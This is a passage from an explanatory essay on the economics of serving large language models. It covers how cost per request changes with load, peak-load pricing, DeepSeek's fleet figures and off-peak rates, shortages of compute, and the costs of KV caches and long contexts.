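Meeting the target raises the cost by 13% to 91%, though some of that increase comes from the wide gaps between the tested rates. Between one request per second and full load, the cost fell by a factor of 17.5 for Mixtral at 16-bit precision and 36.3 for Qwen at 8-bit. Llama and Qwen both cost about $7.60 at one request per second, because the same hourly price is spread over the same few tokens. The faster setup then reaches a lower cost at full load, so a higher factor does not indicate a worse server.

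Patil repeated the experiment on older A100 chips and found that the cost fell by a factor of 7.0 to 11.4. The drop is smaller because a slower chip reaches capacity sooner. The A100's lower rent, which Patil also gives as a reason, cannot affect the ratio because it is the same at every rate. One of the A100 tests supports keeping replicas small. Running Mixtral on four chips instead of two raised its top throughput by only a third, so each token cost 50% more.

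The test requests were random text of fixed length, and Patil switched off speculative decoding and *prefix caching*, in which the server reuses the cache of an earlier text when a new request starts the same way. Follow-up tests on Llama and Qwen at 8-bit precision changed some of these conditions. With requests of varying length, the cost fell by even larger factors, 39 and 48. With prefix caching on and prompts that shared their openings, the cost was 20% to 22% lower at 100 requests per second, but hardly changed at 10 or fewer, because the chip was already idle part of the time. The sharp fall in cost therefore seems reliable, but the dollar amounts depend on the requests and the rent.

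### The twenty-sixth request per second

Patil's figures for Llama show what a step costs. Suppose a firm runs one chip at $6.98 an hour and takes 25 requests per second as its limit. It serves 90,000 requests an hour at about $0.00008 each. (Patil's $0.37 per million tokens works out slightly higher, at $0.00009 per request, probably because it includes the few seconds the server spent finishing the last answers after new requests had stopped.)

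If each user sends a message every two minutes, the firm has 3,000 active users. Another 120 would raise the load from 25 to 26 requests per second and require a second chip. The firm would then pay $13.96 an hour for 93,600 requests, or about $0.00015 each, nearly double the old average. If the second chip were charged only to the new users, it would cost them $0.0019 per request, 25 times the old average. The next 2,880 users would add almost nothing to the bill, and at 50 requests per second the average would be back at $0.00008.

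The firm can delay the purchase for a while by accepting slower answers during short surges. This does not work for lasting growth, because the queue keeps getting longer as long as requests arrive faster than the server can process them.

### One server or a thousand

The same step matters much less to a large operator. With the same chip and the same limit, the costs are:

| Requests per second | Chips | Cost per hour | Cost per million requests |
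|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | $6.98 | $78 |
| 26 | 2 | $13.96 | $149 |
| 250 | 10 | $69.80 | $78 |
| 251 | 11 | $76.78 | $85 |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | $6,980 | $78 |
| 25,001 | 1,001 | $6,987 | $78 |

The extra chip costs $6.98 an hour in every case. It raises average cost by 92% for the firm with one chip, by 10% for the operator with ten, and by less than 0.1% for the operator with a thousand. For a fleet that large, the long-run marginal cost is practically constant at about $78 per million requests. Most new users do not trigger a purchase, but each brings the next purchase slightly closer, and an operator whose fleet keeps growing buys chips all the time.

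Chen and colleagues simulated a growing fleet of H100s that had to deliver 99% of first tokens within half a second. The fleet needed 4 chips at 25 requests per second, 7 at 100, 12 at 200 and 23 at 400. The yearly cost per request per second of capacity fell from about $5,600 to $2,000, partly because random surges even out in a larger fleet. Over the whole range, each added request per second cost about $1,800 a year, so the average cost approaches this long-run marginal cost as the fleet grows. The dollar amounts are only illustrative, because the simulation assumes a single chip can serve a 70-billion-parameter model, which would not fit in an H100's memory at 16-bit precision.

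Large operators still face some steps in cost. Each model needs its own replicas, so even a rarely used model takes up at least one whole replica. Some operators let several models share a pool of chips and switch between them. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026) describes a way to switch within seconds. An operator that has filled a data centre also needs another building and power supply before it can add more chips.

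### New replicas take minutes to start

A new replica takes two to ten minutes to start, according to Liu and Hu, and the step formula leaves out this delay. The new machine has to fetch and load the weights, which take up 14 to 140 gigabytes for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and then prepare the chip's software. Larger models can take longer. When Hyperstack, a cloud company, started Kimi K3 on 32 H100s at a total of $64 an hour, the model took eleven minutes to start, so the chips cost almost $12 before it could serve any requests.

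An operator that waits until its servers are full is therefore always late. Liu and Hu simulated a service whose load rose from 5 to 15 requests per second in bursts, with a start-up delay of three minutes and a target of two seconds for the first token:

| How the operator sets the number of replicas | Average number of replicas | Requests that missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| By current requests per second | 2.1 | 53% |
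| By current tokens per second | 4.8 | 21% |
| By tokens expected in three minutes | 9.9 | 1.4% |
| The same, with a safety margin | 9.5 | 0.5% |
| Always eight, chosen with hindsight | 8.0 | 0.2% |

Liu and Hu credit most of the improvement to looking ahead. But the operator that looked ahead also ran twice as many replicas as the one that tracked current tokens, so some of the gain may come from the extra capacity. They also tested looking ahead on real A100s, with up to four replicas and a one-minute delay. It reduced the share of late first tokens from 63.5% to 3.7%, which is better evidence that timing matters.

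The comparison with the last row shows how many extra replicas an operator needs when it is uncertain about load. An operator that knew the load in advance could have managed with 8 replicas, while the best of the cheaper forecasting methods used 9.5, about a fifth more.

### Spare capacity for failures

Chips also break down. Chen and colleagues calculate the share of time that a node is available from how often it fails and how long repairs take. A node that fails 6.5 times in 1,000 days and takes two days to repair is available 98.7% of the time. To allow for failures, the operator divides the number of nodes it needs by that share and rounds up. Chen and colleagues also cite a rule of thumb that assumes 95% availability.

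Under that rule, an operator that needs a thousand servers buys 1,053, which adds about 5% to its costs. One that needs ten buys eleven. A firm that needs one has to buy two if it wants the service to survive a breakdown, so it pays double from its first user.

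## Daily peaks, idle hours and shortages of capacity

An operator needs enough servers for its busiest hour, because few people will wait until a quieter time for an answer. Many of those servers are mostly idle for the rest of the day. A user who arrives at the peak adds to the number of servers needed, but at night the same user would use capacity the operator is already paying for.

Take the chip from Patil's experiment, which costs $6.98 an hour and handles about 25 requests per second, and suppose that an operator has this load:

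| Time of day | Requests per second | Chips needed | Chips idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day (8 hours) | 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Evening (8 hours) | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| Night (8 hours) | 250 | 10 | 30 |

The operator pays for 40 chips 24 hours a day, about $6,700 a day. If new users send another 25 requests per second for eight hours during the day, the operator needs a forty-first chip, at $168 a day. These 720,000 requests cost $233 per million, three times the $78 per million for a chip that is busy day and night. If the users sent the same requests at night, the operator would need no new chip and would pay less than a dollar more for electricity.

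The cost of serving a person depends on how much they use the service during the operator's busiest hour. Someone who runs a very large job every Sunday night may cost less to serve than someone who asks a few questions every weekday at 10 a.m.

### Peak-load pricing

Economists worked out how to charge for this kind of service, mostly with electricity in mind. Marcel Boiteux, who later ran France's state power company, published a theory of *peak-load pricing* in 1949, and the American economist Peter Steiner reached similar results in 1957.

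Suppose that a unit of capacity costs k per day and that using it for one period of the day costs a further r. If the operator buys one more unit, it has that unit in every period. The purchase is worthwhile as long as the customers who would use the unit over the whole day would together pay more than it costs. The operator should therefore expand until

(p₁ − r) + (p₂ − r) + (p₃ − r) = k

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prices in the three periods. In a period with spare capacity the price should be r, because turning away anybody willing to pay r gains nothing. Such a period adds zero to the sum, so the customers in the full periods pay for all of the capacity. In the example, daytime users would pay $233 per million requests plus electricity, and everybody else would pay about a dollar.

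A gap that wide would lead many daytime users to switch to the evening. Steiner showed that if enough of them switch to use all the capacity in the evening as well, evening users also have to pay towards it. The two surcharges still add up to $233, but the split depends on what each group is willing to pay. It might be $153 by day and $80 in the evening.

### DeepSeek's fleet over 24 hours

AI companies rarely publish their daily load. DeepSeek did so once, in an overview of its serving system posted on 1 March 2025. The figures cover its V3 and R1 models for the 24 hours from noon on Thursday 27 February, Beijing time.

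The two models occupied 278 nodes at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight NVIDIA H800 chips in each node. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives

226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072 for the day.

Because load was high by day and low at night, DeepSeek used all its nodes for serving at the peak and turned some of them over to research and training at night. Keeping all 278 nodes on serving for the whole day would have cost $106,752, or 23% more:

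| | Some nodes released at night | Peak capacity held all day |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes | 226.75 | 278 |
| Cost for the day | $87,072 | $106,752 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Theoretical profit over cost | 545% | 426% |

The difference of $19,680 is the rent on 1,230 node-hours. DeepSeek still had to pay for those hours, so it saved that amount only if the research was worth as much.

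The models processed 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were already in a cache, and wrote 168 billion output tokens. On average, a node handled 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those rates, the day's work needs about 95 nodes for prefill and 131 for decode, which matches the reported average of 226.75 nodes. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, well below the 35 that Epoch AI takes as the slowest acceptable speed today. A faster service would have needed more nodes.

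DeepSeek then calculated that it would have earned $562,027 if it had billed every token at R1's prices, which were $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 for other input and $2.19 for output. The often-quoted 545% margin comes from this figure. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, calculated that the revenue would come to just over $200 million a year.

DeepSeek wrote that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical amount because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. The Decoder's *Deepseek's language models could deliver massive profits even priced far below OpenAI* noted that only sales to developers brought in money. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) pointed out that the calculation also covers only the cost of running the models, not training them. Still, DeepSeek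 needed to collect only 15.5% of the theoretical amount to cover the rent on its servers, though the figures do not show whether the company made a profit.

DeepSeek's figures also understate how much demand varies. They cover 24 hours that included no weekend, and the number of nodes probably fell less than the number of requests, because each decode unit takes up 18 nodes and the company can only release whole units.

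Other fleets may have more idle time than DeepSeek's. If idle machines aren't used for other work, a fleet's idle share is one minus the ratio of average load to peak load, which is 18% for DeepSeek. A post on vLLM's discussion forum, *Structural GPU waste in DeepSeek-R1 inference anyone else measuring this*, gives an idle share of 44% for models that the Chinese company Alibaba serves, based on 3.5 billion requests. The post gives little detail about its method, so this figure is only a rough indication.

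### Off-peak prices

DeepSeek's night discounts of 2025 were an early form of peak-load pricing. In August 2026 the company introduced a new version of this pricing along with its V4 Pro model, with off-peak rates at half the peak rates (DeepSeek, 2026). In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Pro at $3.96 per million output tokens at peak times and $1.98 off-peak, and at $1.32 and $0.66 per million uncached input tokens.

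DeepSeek charges peak rates from 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday. These are office hours with a lunch break, which suggests that people at work cause most of the peak. At first DeepSeek also charged peak rates at weekends, but it stopped after a week. In September it extended the off-peak rate to Chinese public holidays, according to the financial news site 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026).

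The off-peak rate is a discount only compared with the new peak rate. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that one price had risen from $0.28 per million tokens to $1.32 at peak times. The off-peak rate, at half of that, is still more than twice the old price. DeepSeek had planned a much smaller increase. In June, Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*, gave the coming peak price for V4 Pro's output as $1.77, less than half of what the company eventually charged.

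Daily peaks cannot explain an increase at all hours. DeepSeek had improved the model in the meantime, and the company may also be short of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 at about 10%, against 72% for the United States.

A two-to-one ratio of peak to off-peak prices could be about right for DeepSeek, because it can use idle nodes for its own research. A node at $16 an hour costs $2,688 a week, and 35 of the week's 168 hours are peak hours. If the nodes had no other use off-peak, the off-peak price would be close to zero and peak customers would have to cover the whole rent, at $76.80 per node-hour. But if an off-peak node-hour is worth about $13 to DeepSeek's researchers, a peak price of about $26, twice as much, covers the rest. Nobody outside the company knows whether it reasoned this way, and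 a simple half-price rule is also easier to advertise. Still, the example shows why an operator with its own use for idle chips has less reason to sell them cheaply off-peak.

### Work that can wait

Batch processing is more useful to the operator than an off-peak price because the operator, rather than the customer, chooses when the job runs. It can run the job whenever load turns out to be low and hold it back during an unexpected surge. That flexibility helps explain the half-price batch rates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a page from a small provider, lists the same discount on DeepSeek's model and recommends it for long agent tasks and large-scale testing.

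OpenAI's smaller discounts for waits of up to two or eight hours fit the same logic. A two-hour delay gets a job past a short surge, but a job that arrives at ten in the morning has to wait most of a working day for the daily peak to end.

Time-of-day prices can also cause difficulties for customers that resell access to models. One such company, APIYI, observes that a single developer can move jobs to the small hours, but a reseller does not control when its many customers use the models and has to decide how to pass the varying price on to them.

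### Limits at busy times

Operators can also restrict peak use directly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic reduced quotas during peak hours and encouraged people to use its models at other times. A limit on total use does less to reduce peak demand, because subscribers can use up their whole allowance on a weekday morning.

DeepSeek allows each customer at most 500 requests in progress at once for V4 Pro and 2,500 for the smaller V4 Flash. This keeps any single customer from adding much to the peak, but when thousands of customers arrive together, the operator still has to let them queue or turn some away.

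### Research on spare chips

DeepSeek's practice of giving nodes to researchers at night requires no customers, so it is attractive to companies that develop their own models. A replica takes minutes to start, so the company can return the nodes to serving before the morning rush. The borrowed hours are better suited to experiments that can stop and resume than to a long training run that needs a fixed number of chips for weeks.

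A company that only serves other people's models has no such use for its idle hours. It has to sell those hours, or rent its chips by the hour and return them at night.

Reusing spare nodes for research also changes what a night-time user costs. Serving the user takes a little electricity if the node would otherwise be idle, but if researchers would otherwise have it, the cost is the value of the experiment they would have run. One more request rarely takes a node away from research, because it usually fits on one that is already serving users, but a lasting increase in night-time use does.

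### When the chips are all in use

During a shortage every hour is busy, and a new user's main cost is the opportunity cost of the work they displace. By DeepSeek's figures, a node-hour cost $16 in rent and would have brought in $103 at R1's prices. If every node is full and a free user takes capacity that a customer would have paid those prices for, serving the free user costs DeepSeek $103 per node-hour in lost revenue, more than six times the rent.

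Research has an opportunity cost too. If DeepSeek had found enough buyers to fill the 1,230 node-hours it released, even at half of R1's prices, it would have earned about $63,500 a day, three times the rent on those hours. Its overnight research would have had to be worth at least that much to justify giving up the revenue. Without those buyers, the research cost only what the hours would have earned in some other use.

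Operators cannot always end a shortage by paying more. Li and Bye write in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. New data centres also take time to build. One company can outbid another for chips, but for a year or two that mostly changes who has them.

### Is demand outgrowing supply?

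Epoch AI compared the two in May 2026. For supply, it took the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and assumed that all of them served Kimi K2.6. They could generate 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion with 25,000 input tokens, which is typical of programming agents, and 500 million with 128,000. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year.

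Demand is harder to measure. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, including input, and an outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion. Both figures had grown roughly tenfold in a year. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as engineers at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

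At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. If demand starts at 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 6 billion, demand overtakes supply in less than five months. If demand starts at 200 million, with the same supply, it takes a little over three years. Whether a shortage is imminent therefore depends on the starting levels as well as the growth rates, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain.

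Another weakness of the tenfold figure is that it counts only the tokens providers processed, which their hardware limits. If tokens grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4 times, providers must have used smaller or more efficient models, kept their machines busier, or used a larger share of their chips for serving. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind these totals are. Demand for large models may have grown much more slowly than the totals, or faster than providers could serve it.

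Supply has since looked somewhat better. In November 2026, Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times, based on chip sales and an index of how well each chip serves models. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period. Measuring computing power alone would have missed much of the gain, because decode depends heavily on memory.

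The 4.6-fold estimate does not simply replace the earlier 3.4-fold one, because it covers a past year and concerns agents, while the earlier figure is a projection for one model at a fixed request length. Both are well below ten. Growth in the computing power added each quarter has also slowed. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it has been about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

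A single company can still grow faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that others still own or use much of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. Companies that spend this much can take chips from smaller rivals and uses other than language models, so a shortage may affect those buyers first.

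## Why long contexts and long answers cost more to serve

The users in a batch share each reading of the model's weights, but each needs their own KV cache, so a larger batch doesn't lower the cache cost per user. That cost grows with every token in the conversation.

### Two conversations on one rack

Kimi K2.6 adds about 35 kilobytes to the cache for each token. In Epoch AI's example, the 72-chip rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, and the weights take up half a terabyte. The rest is available for caches:

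| | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one conversation's cache | 280 MB | 4.5 GB |
| Conversations that fit beside the weights | 46,000 | 2,900 |
| Conversations whose caches add up to the size of the weights | 1,800 | 110 |
| Memory time that one more conversation adds per 1,000 output tokens | 0.5 ms | 7.8 ms |

These counts assume that the rack stores each cache only once and needs no memory for anything else. They are far higher than the number of requests the rack can serve at a reasonable speed. With the corrections for real hardware, it can handle about 10,000 requests of 8,000 tokens at 35 tokens per second. If each request has 128,000 tokens, reading the caches alone limits the rack to about 800 requests.

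A long input also needs more arithmetic. During prefill, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, a calculation called *attention*. Doubling the input doubles both the number of tokens and the average number of earlier tokens each is compared with, so this part of the work quadruples. This is why the critical batch size falls from about 870 requests to 130 when the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000. At 130 requests, each one takes about 8 milliseconds of the ideal rack's time instead of 1.5, more than five times as much for three times the input.

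Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips can produce 20 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with inputs of 128,000. Each answer therefore takes forty times as much chip time with the longer input. A factor of 16 comes from the number of input tokens, and the remaining factor of 2.5 comes mainly from attention, which takes more chip time per input token as the input grows.

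Epoch AI assumes nothing is cached from earlier requests, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens each time. In a long conversation, most of those tokens were also in the previous request, and an operator that has kept their cache can skip most of this work. The 500 million figure is therefore too low for a service that reuses caches well.

### A formula for long answers

Long answers, by contrast, are expensive because the cache keeps growing while the model writes. In *SnowballCost*, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for answers of up to a million tokens. They kept the models from stopping early so that each answer ran to exactly the length they wanted.

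For a single request with a short prompt, they describe the decode time of an answer of L tokens as

decode time = cL + dL²

The first term covers the time that is the same at every step, which goes to reading the weights and to a fixed software delay. The second covers the time spent reading the cache. At step t the chips read t tokens' worth of cache, which adds up to about L²/2 over all the steps, so the constant d is half the time it takes to read one token's cache.

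A long prompt adds a third term, 2d × (prompt length) × L, because the chips also have to read the prompt's cache at every step. Feng and colleagues leave this term out because it changed their results by less than 0.5%, but it matters when someone asks a question about a whole book.

For Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a small model that accepts a million tokens, running on four A800 chips, they found c = 5.70 milliseconds and d = 5.65 billionths of a second. This gives:

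| Length of answer | Weights and fixed delay | Cache | Cache's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 29 s | 0.1 s | 0.5% |
| 131,000 tokens | 747 s | 97 s | 11.5% |
| 524,000 tokens | 2,987 s | 1,551 s | 34% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 5,700 s | 5,650 s | 50% |

The two terms are equal when L = c/d, which is about 1.01 million tokens here. Feng and colleagues call this the *break length*. A million-token answer took 1.8 times as long as predicted by a straight line through the 131,000-token result, or 1.67 times as long with SGLang, another serving program. That line already includes some of the time the cache adds at 131,000 tokens. The million-token answer takes about twice as long as a forecast based on short answers would predict.

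With c and d fitted to answers of 131,000 and 262,000 tokens, the formula predicted the measured time at a million tokens to within 4.3%, while a purely linear forecast was 40% too low. But the break length depends heavily on software. For a 72-billion-parameter model on four A800s, it was 29,000 tokens with a basic research program and more than a million with vLLM or SGLang.

These lengths are far beyond ordinary use. In four public collections of chatbot conversations, 99% of answers are shorter than 2,500 tokens, and most of the sellers' limits are well below a million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, gives a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. At ordinary lengths, the cache's growth hardly matters for a user who has the machine to themselves.

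### Batching helps long answers less

It matters much sooner on a busy server, where each user pays only a small share of the cost of the weights. Feng and colleagues measured how many tokens per second the same four chips produced for one user and for 64:

| Length of answers | 1 user | 64 users | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 175 | 7,380 | 42× |
| 8,000 tokens | 175 | 6,438 | 37× |
| 32,000 tokens | 171 | 3,842 | 22.5× |

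A single user gets almost the same speed at every length. With 64 users, each token of a 32,000-token answer takes nearly twice as much server time as a token of a 2,000-token answer. Feng and colleagues fitted a formula to these batches. It puts the length at which the cache takes as much server time as everything else at about a million tokens for one user and about 30,000 for 64. Models that reason at length before answering reach the 30,000-token range at least occasionally.

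This creates a problem for a seller that charges the same price for every output token. If the price is r per token and the machine costs κ per second, a request earns rL but costs κ(cL + dL²). It loses money beyond

L = (r/κ − c) / d

Feng and colleagues call this the *loss length*. They give no dollar examples because prices and costs differ between sellers, but Zhuang and colleagues' estimate of $1.58 an hour for a pair of A800s can illustrate it. At that rate, four chips cost $3.16 an hour, and a short answer for a single user costs about $5 per million tokens. A seller charging $7.50 per million tokens loses money on answers longer than 500,000 tokens, and one charging $10 loses money on answers longer than a million.

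With 64 users, short answers cost about 11 cents per million tokens. A price of 22 cents is about twice that, but it covers the cost only up to about 30,000 tokens.

Some sellers charge more for long contexts, based on the length of the prompt rather than the answer. For prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price and raises its output price by half for the entire request. A prompt just below the threshold costs $2.72, and one just above it costs $5.44. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists an even larger increase for the company's smallest current model, Claude Haiku 5.5, whose prices are five times higher for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens.

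### One very long answer in a hundred

Feng and colleagues also sent 1,000 requests at once to eight A800s running the 72-billion-parameter model, 11 of them for answers of roughly 128,000 tokens and the rest for answers of ordinary length. The ordinary requests finished after 105 seconds. The 11 long ones took about 10,900 seconds, about 100 times as long.

Most of that difference comes from more output and slower generation, not from the growing cache. The long requests produced about 1.4 million tokens, about 3.6 times as many as all the ordinary ones together. The server also generated them more slowly, at 130 tokens per second in total instead of 3,700, because only 11 users were left to share each reading of the weights. Multiplied together, the increase in tokens and the drop in speed give a factor of about 100.

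In a running service, new requests would fill the empty places in the batch. Feng and colleagues tested this by sending one request per second for 15 minutes. Ordinary requests continued to finish as fast as they arrived while the number of long requests in progress rose from zero to nine. The figure of 100 therefore applies to a server that has run out of other work. On a busy server, the long requests instead take up memory and time that other users could have used.

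The long requests hardly slowed the ordinary ones. In a test with steady arrivals, the median time to the first token for ordinary requests rose from 0.10 to 0.12 seconds, and the median time to finish rose from 11.3 to 11.7 seconds. All ordinary requests still met the targets of 2 seconds for the first token and 60 seconds for the full answer.

However, most of them had finished before the long answers' caches became large. Those that arrived in the last three minutes took 17.6 seconds instead of 11.3. That is probably a better guide to a service that always has a few very long answers in progress.

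The long requests mainly slowed each other down. When the server handled 6 of them at full length, each took 1.75 times as long as when it handled 2. With 11, their caches no longer fit in memory together, so some requests had to wait, and each took three times as long.

### How prefix caching works

An operator cannot share one user's cache with an unrelated user, but it can keep a cache for a later request that begins with the same text. Suppose a developer sends a 100,000-token manual with a question about it. On Anthropic's service, prefix caching then works as follows:

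1. The developer marks the end of the manual. The server computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of everything up to the mark, and checks whether it has a cache with the same fingerprint.
2. If it has none, it runs prefill on the whole prompt. It keeps the manual's KV cache and the fingerprint once the answer begins.
3. When the developer asks another question about the manual, the server finds the fingerprint, reuses the cache and runs prefill only on the new question.
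4. Each use restarts a five-minute clock. If nobody uses the cache in that time, the server deletes it soon afterwards. For a higher price, the developer can extend the period to an hour.

In a conversation, the mark for the end of the cached text can move forward automatically, so that each request reuses the stored results for everything up to the previous one. The text must match exactly, because the stored results for each token depend on all the text before it. If a date or time at the top of the prompt changes with each request, the rest of the cache is useless. Anthropic keeps separate caches for different organisations, even if their prompts are identical.

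A cache hit saves prefill, so the answer starts sooner and the arithmetic units do less work. It does not reduce the work of decode, because the chips still have to read the whole cache at every step. Epoch AI's worldwide totals imply that a request with 128,000 new input tokens takes up roughly 100 milliseconds of a rack's time. With a hit on the whole input, the rack would still spend about 26 milliseconds reading the cache during a 1,000-token answer, unless it used speculative decoding to read the cache less often.

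### The cost of keeping a cache

A stored cache takes up memory that other conversations could use. At the rents assumed earlier for the Kimi rack, $72 to $495 an hour, the memory for a million tokens of cache costs between 19 cents and $1.29 an hour. Operators can move caches to cheaper storage, such as the host computer's ordinary memory or solid-state drives, but then have to load them back before the next answer.

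Google charges for this storage separately. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it costs 50 cents per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026, and each reuse saves 67.5 cents per million tokens. Storage pays for itself if the customer reuses the text at least once every 80 minutes or so.

Deciding when to delete a cache is difficult because the server usually can't tell whether a user is thinking or has left. Chen, Waddington and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Storage View of KV Cache* using 11 sets of usage records. In one set, from a consumer chat service running Alibaba's Qwen models, deleting caches after one idle minute would have kept only 22% of the cache hits within conversations. Waiting five minutes would have kept 73%, but about half of the stored material would have belonged to conversations that were already over. Waiting 30 minutes would have kept nearly all the hits, but finished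 conversations would have filled roughly four fifths of the storage.

The best waiting time also differs between services. A signal that a conversation has ended would solve much of the problem, but Chen, Waddington and colleagues note that users often just stop writing. When the researchers modelled 100 simultaneous conversations using another set of chatbot records, paused conversations held 96% of the memory used for individual users' caches.

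Text that many users share, such as a company's standard instructions, is easier to manage because a small part of it accounts for much of the reuse. In the records of a service for business customers, 2.4 gibibytes of cache would have supplied half of the hits between separate sessions, while the full collection of shared text took up 479 gibibytes. An operator of such a service can delete much of the rest with little loss. In a collection of document searches, however, deleting everything that five or fewer sessions had used would have lost 63% of such hits.

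### Why cached input is cheap

A tenth of the normal input price is a common rate for cached input. OpenAI charges it across its GPT-6 models, and Google charges it for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic used it for all its models until recently but now charges less for the newest, and DeepSeek's rate is about a thirtieth. In dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Normal input | Cached input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
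| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 1/10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075, plus storage | 1/10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 1/20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | $0.66 | $0.022 | 1/30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 1/40 |

Anthropic and OpenAI charge 25% extra for the request that first stores the text. If reusing the stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, sending it twice costs 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, so caching saves money from the first reuse. Storing text in Anthropic's one-hour cache costs twice the normal price, so it takes two reuses to save money.

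The Kimi rack suggests why the discount can be so large. In theory, prefill for 8,000 tokens takes a millisecond of arithmetic, while reading their cache during a 200-token answer takes a tenth of a millisecond of memory time. For a 1,000-token answer, reading the cache takes half a millisecond. A tenth of the input price would not cover that, so the output price has to cover some of it.

This is only a rough comparison, and the sellers don't explain their rates. Anthropic's rates alone range from a tenth to a fortieth. Its newer models may have smaller caches, or it may be using low prices to attract customers with long conversations.

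### Models with smaller caches

Developers can also design models that need less cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size for a conventional design as

cache = 2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × bytes per number

For each token, the model stores a key and a value for each key-value head in every layer. A *head* is one of several attention calculations that a layer performs in parallel. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key or value consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes each, so one token takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes. A conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an H100.

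Kimi K2.6 has about fourteen times as many parameters, but its cache is a ninth as large per token. It stores one compressed set of numbers from which it can derive every head's keys and values, instead of storing them separately, and it uses one byte per number instead of two.

DeepSeek has shrunk the cache further. A model can store smaller entries, combine several tokens into one entry, or share entries between layers, and the savings multiply when these methods are used together. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compression and lower precision reduced the cache at a million tokens to about 2% of its size in a common conventional design. Three months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses and 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model used. At that rate, a million-token conversation takes up 890 megabytes, about as much as 25,000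 tokens on Kimi K2.6.

The part that the operator keeps between requests shrank even more, to an eighth of V4-Flash's. The model has an additional small cache for the most recent tokens. The server now rebuilds this cache approximately by processing those tokens again, instead of storing it on disk. DeepSeek found that this hardly affected answer quality.

Compression reduces how much the chips have to store, and *sparse attention* reduces how much they have to read and calculate. For each new token, a small part of the model scores the stored entries and picks the most relevant, 512 in this case. The rest of the layer uses only those. The chips still have to keep the whole cache, because the next token may need different entries. In V4.1-Flash, increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the arithmetic per output token by only a quarter.

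Other designs replace conventional attention in some layers with *linear attention*, which keeps a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers, so only 24 have a cache that grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that K3's cache takes up about 24 gibibytes at a million tokens, 107 times less than if every layer used conventional attention. The linear layers account for only a factor of about four. The rest comes from the paper's assumption that the other 24 layers use a compressed cache like that of Kimi K2.6.

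The saving on real machines may be smaller. AMD puts the capacity of eight chips at about seven conversations of a million tokens each, which implies roughly four times as much memory per conversation. This may be because some setups store copies of the same cache on several chips.

Linear attention also speeds up decode. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) cites a test of Kimi Linear, an earlier model with this design. In that test, each output token took 1.84 milliseconds at a million tokens of context, compared with 11.48 milliseconds when every layer used compressed attention.

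Measurements by Feng and colleagues support the idea behind these designs. In Qwen3.5-397B, only 15 of the 60 layers have a growing cache. When they counted only those layers, their formula predicted the time for a 131,000-token answer to within 1% of the measured value.

Even with a smaller cache, a model must still run prefill on every token of a long prompt the first time it reads it. V4.1-Flash cuts that work nearly in half by running most of the prompt through only the lower 20 of its 40 layers and deriving the upper layers' main cache from the result.

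## What programmers who run agents cost to serve

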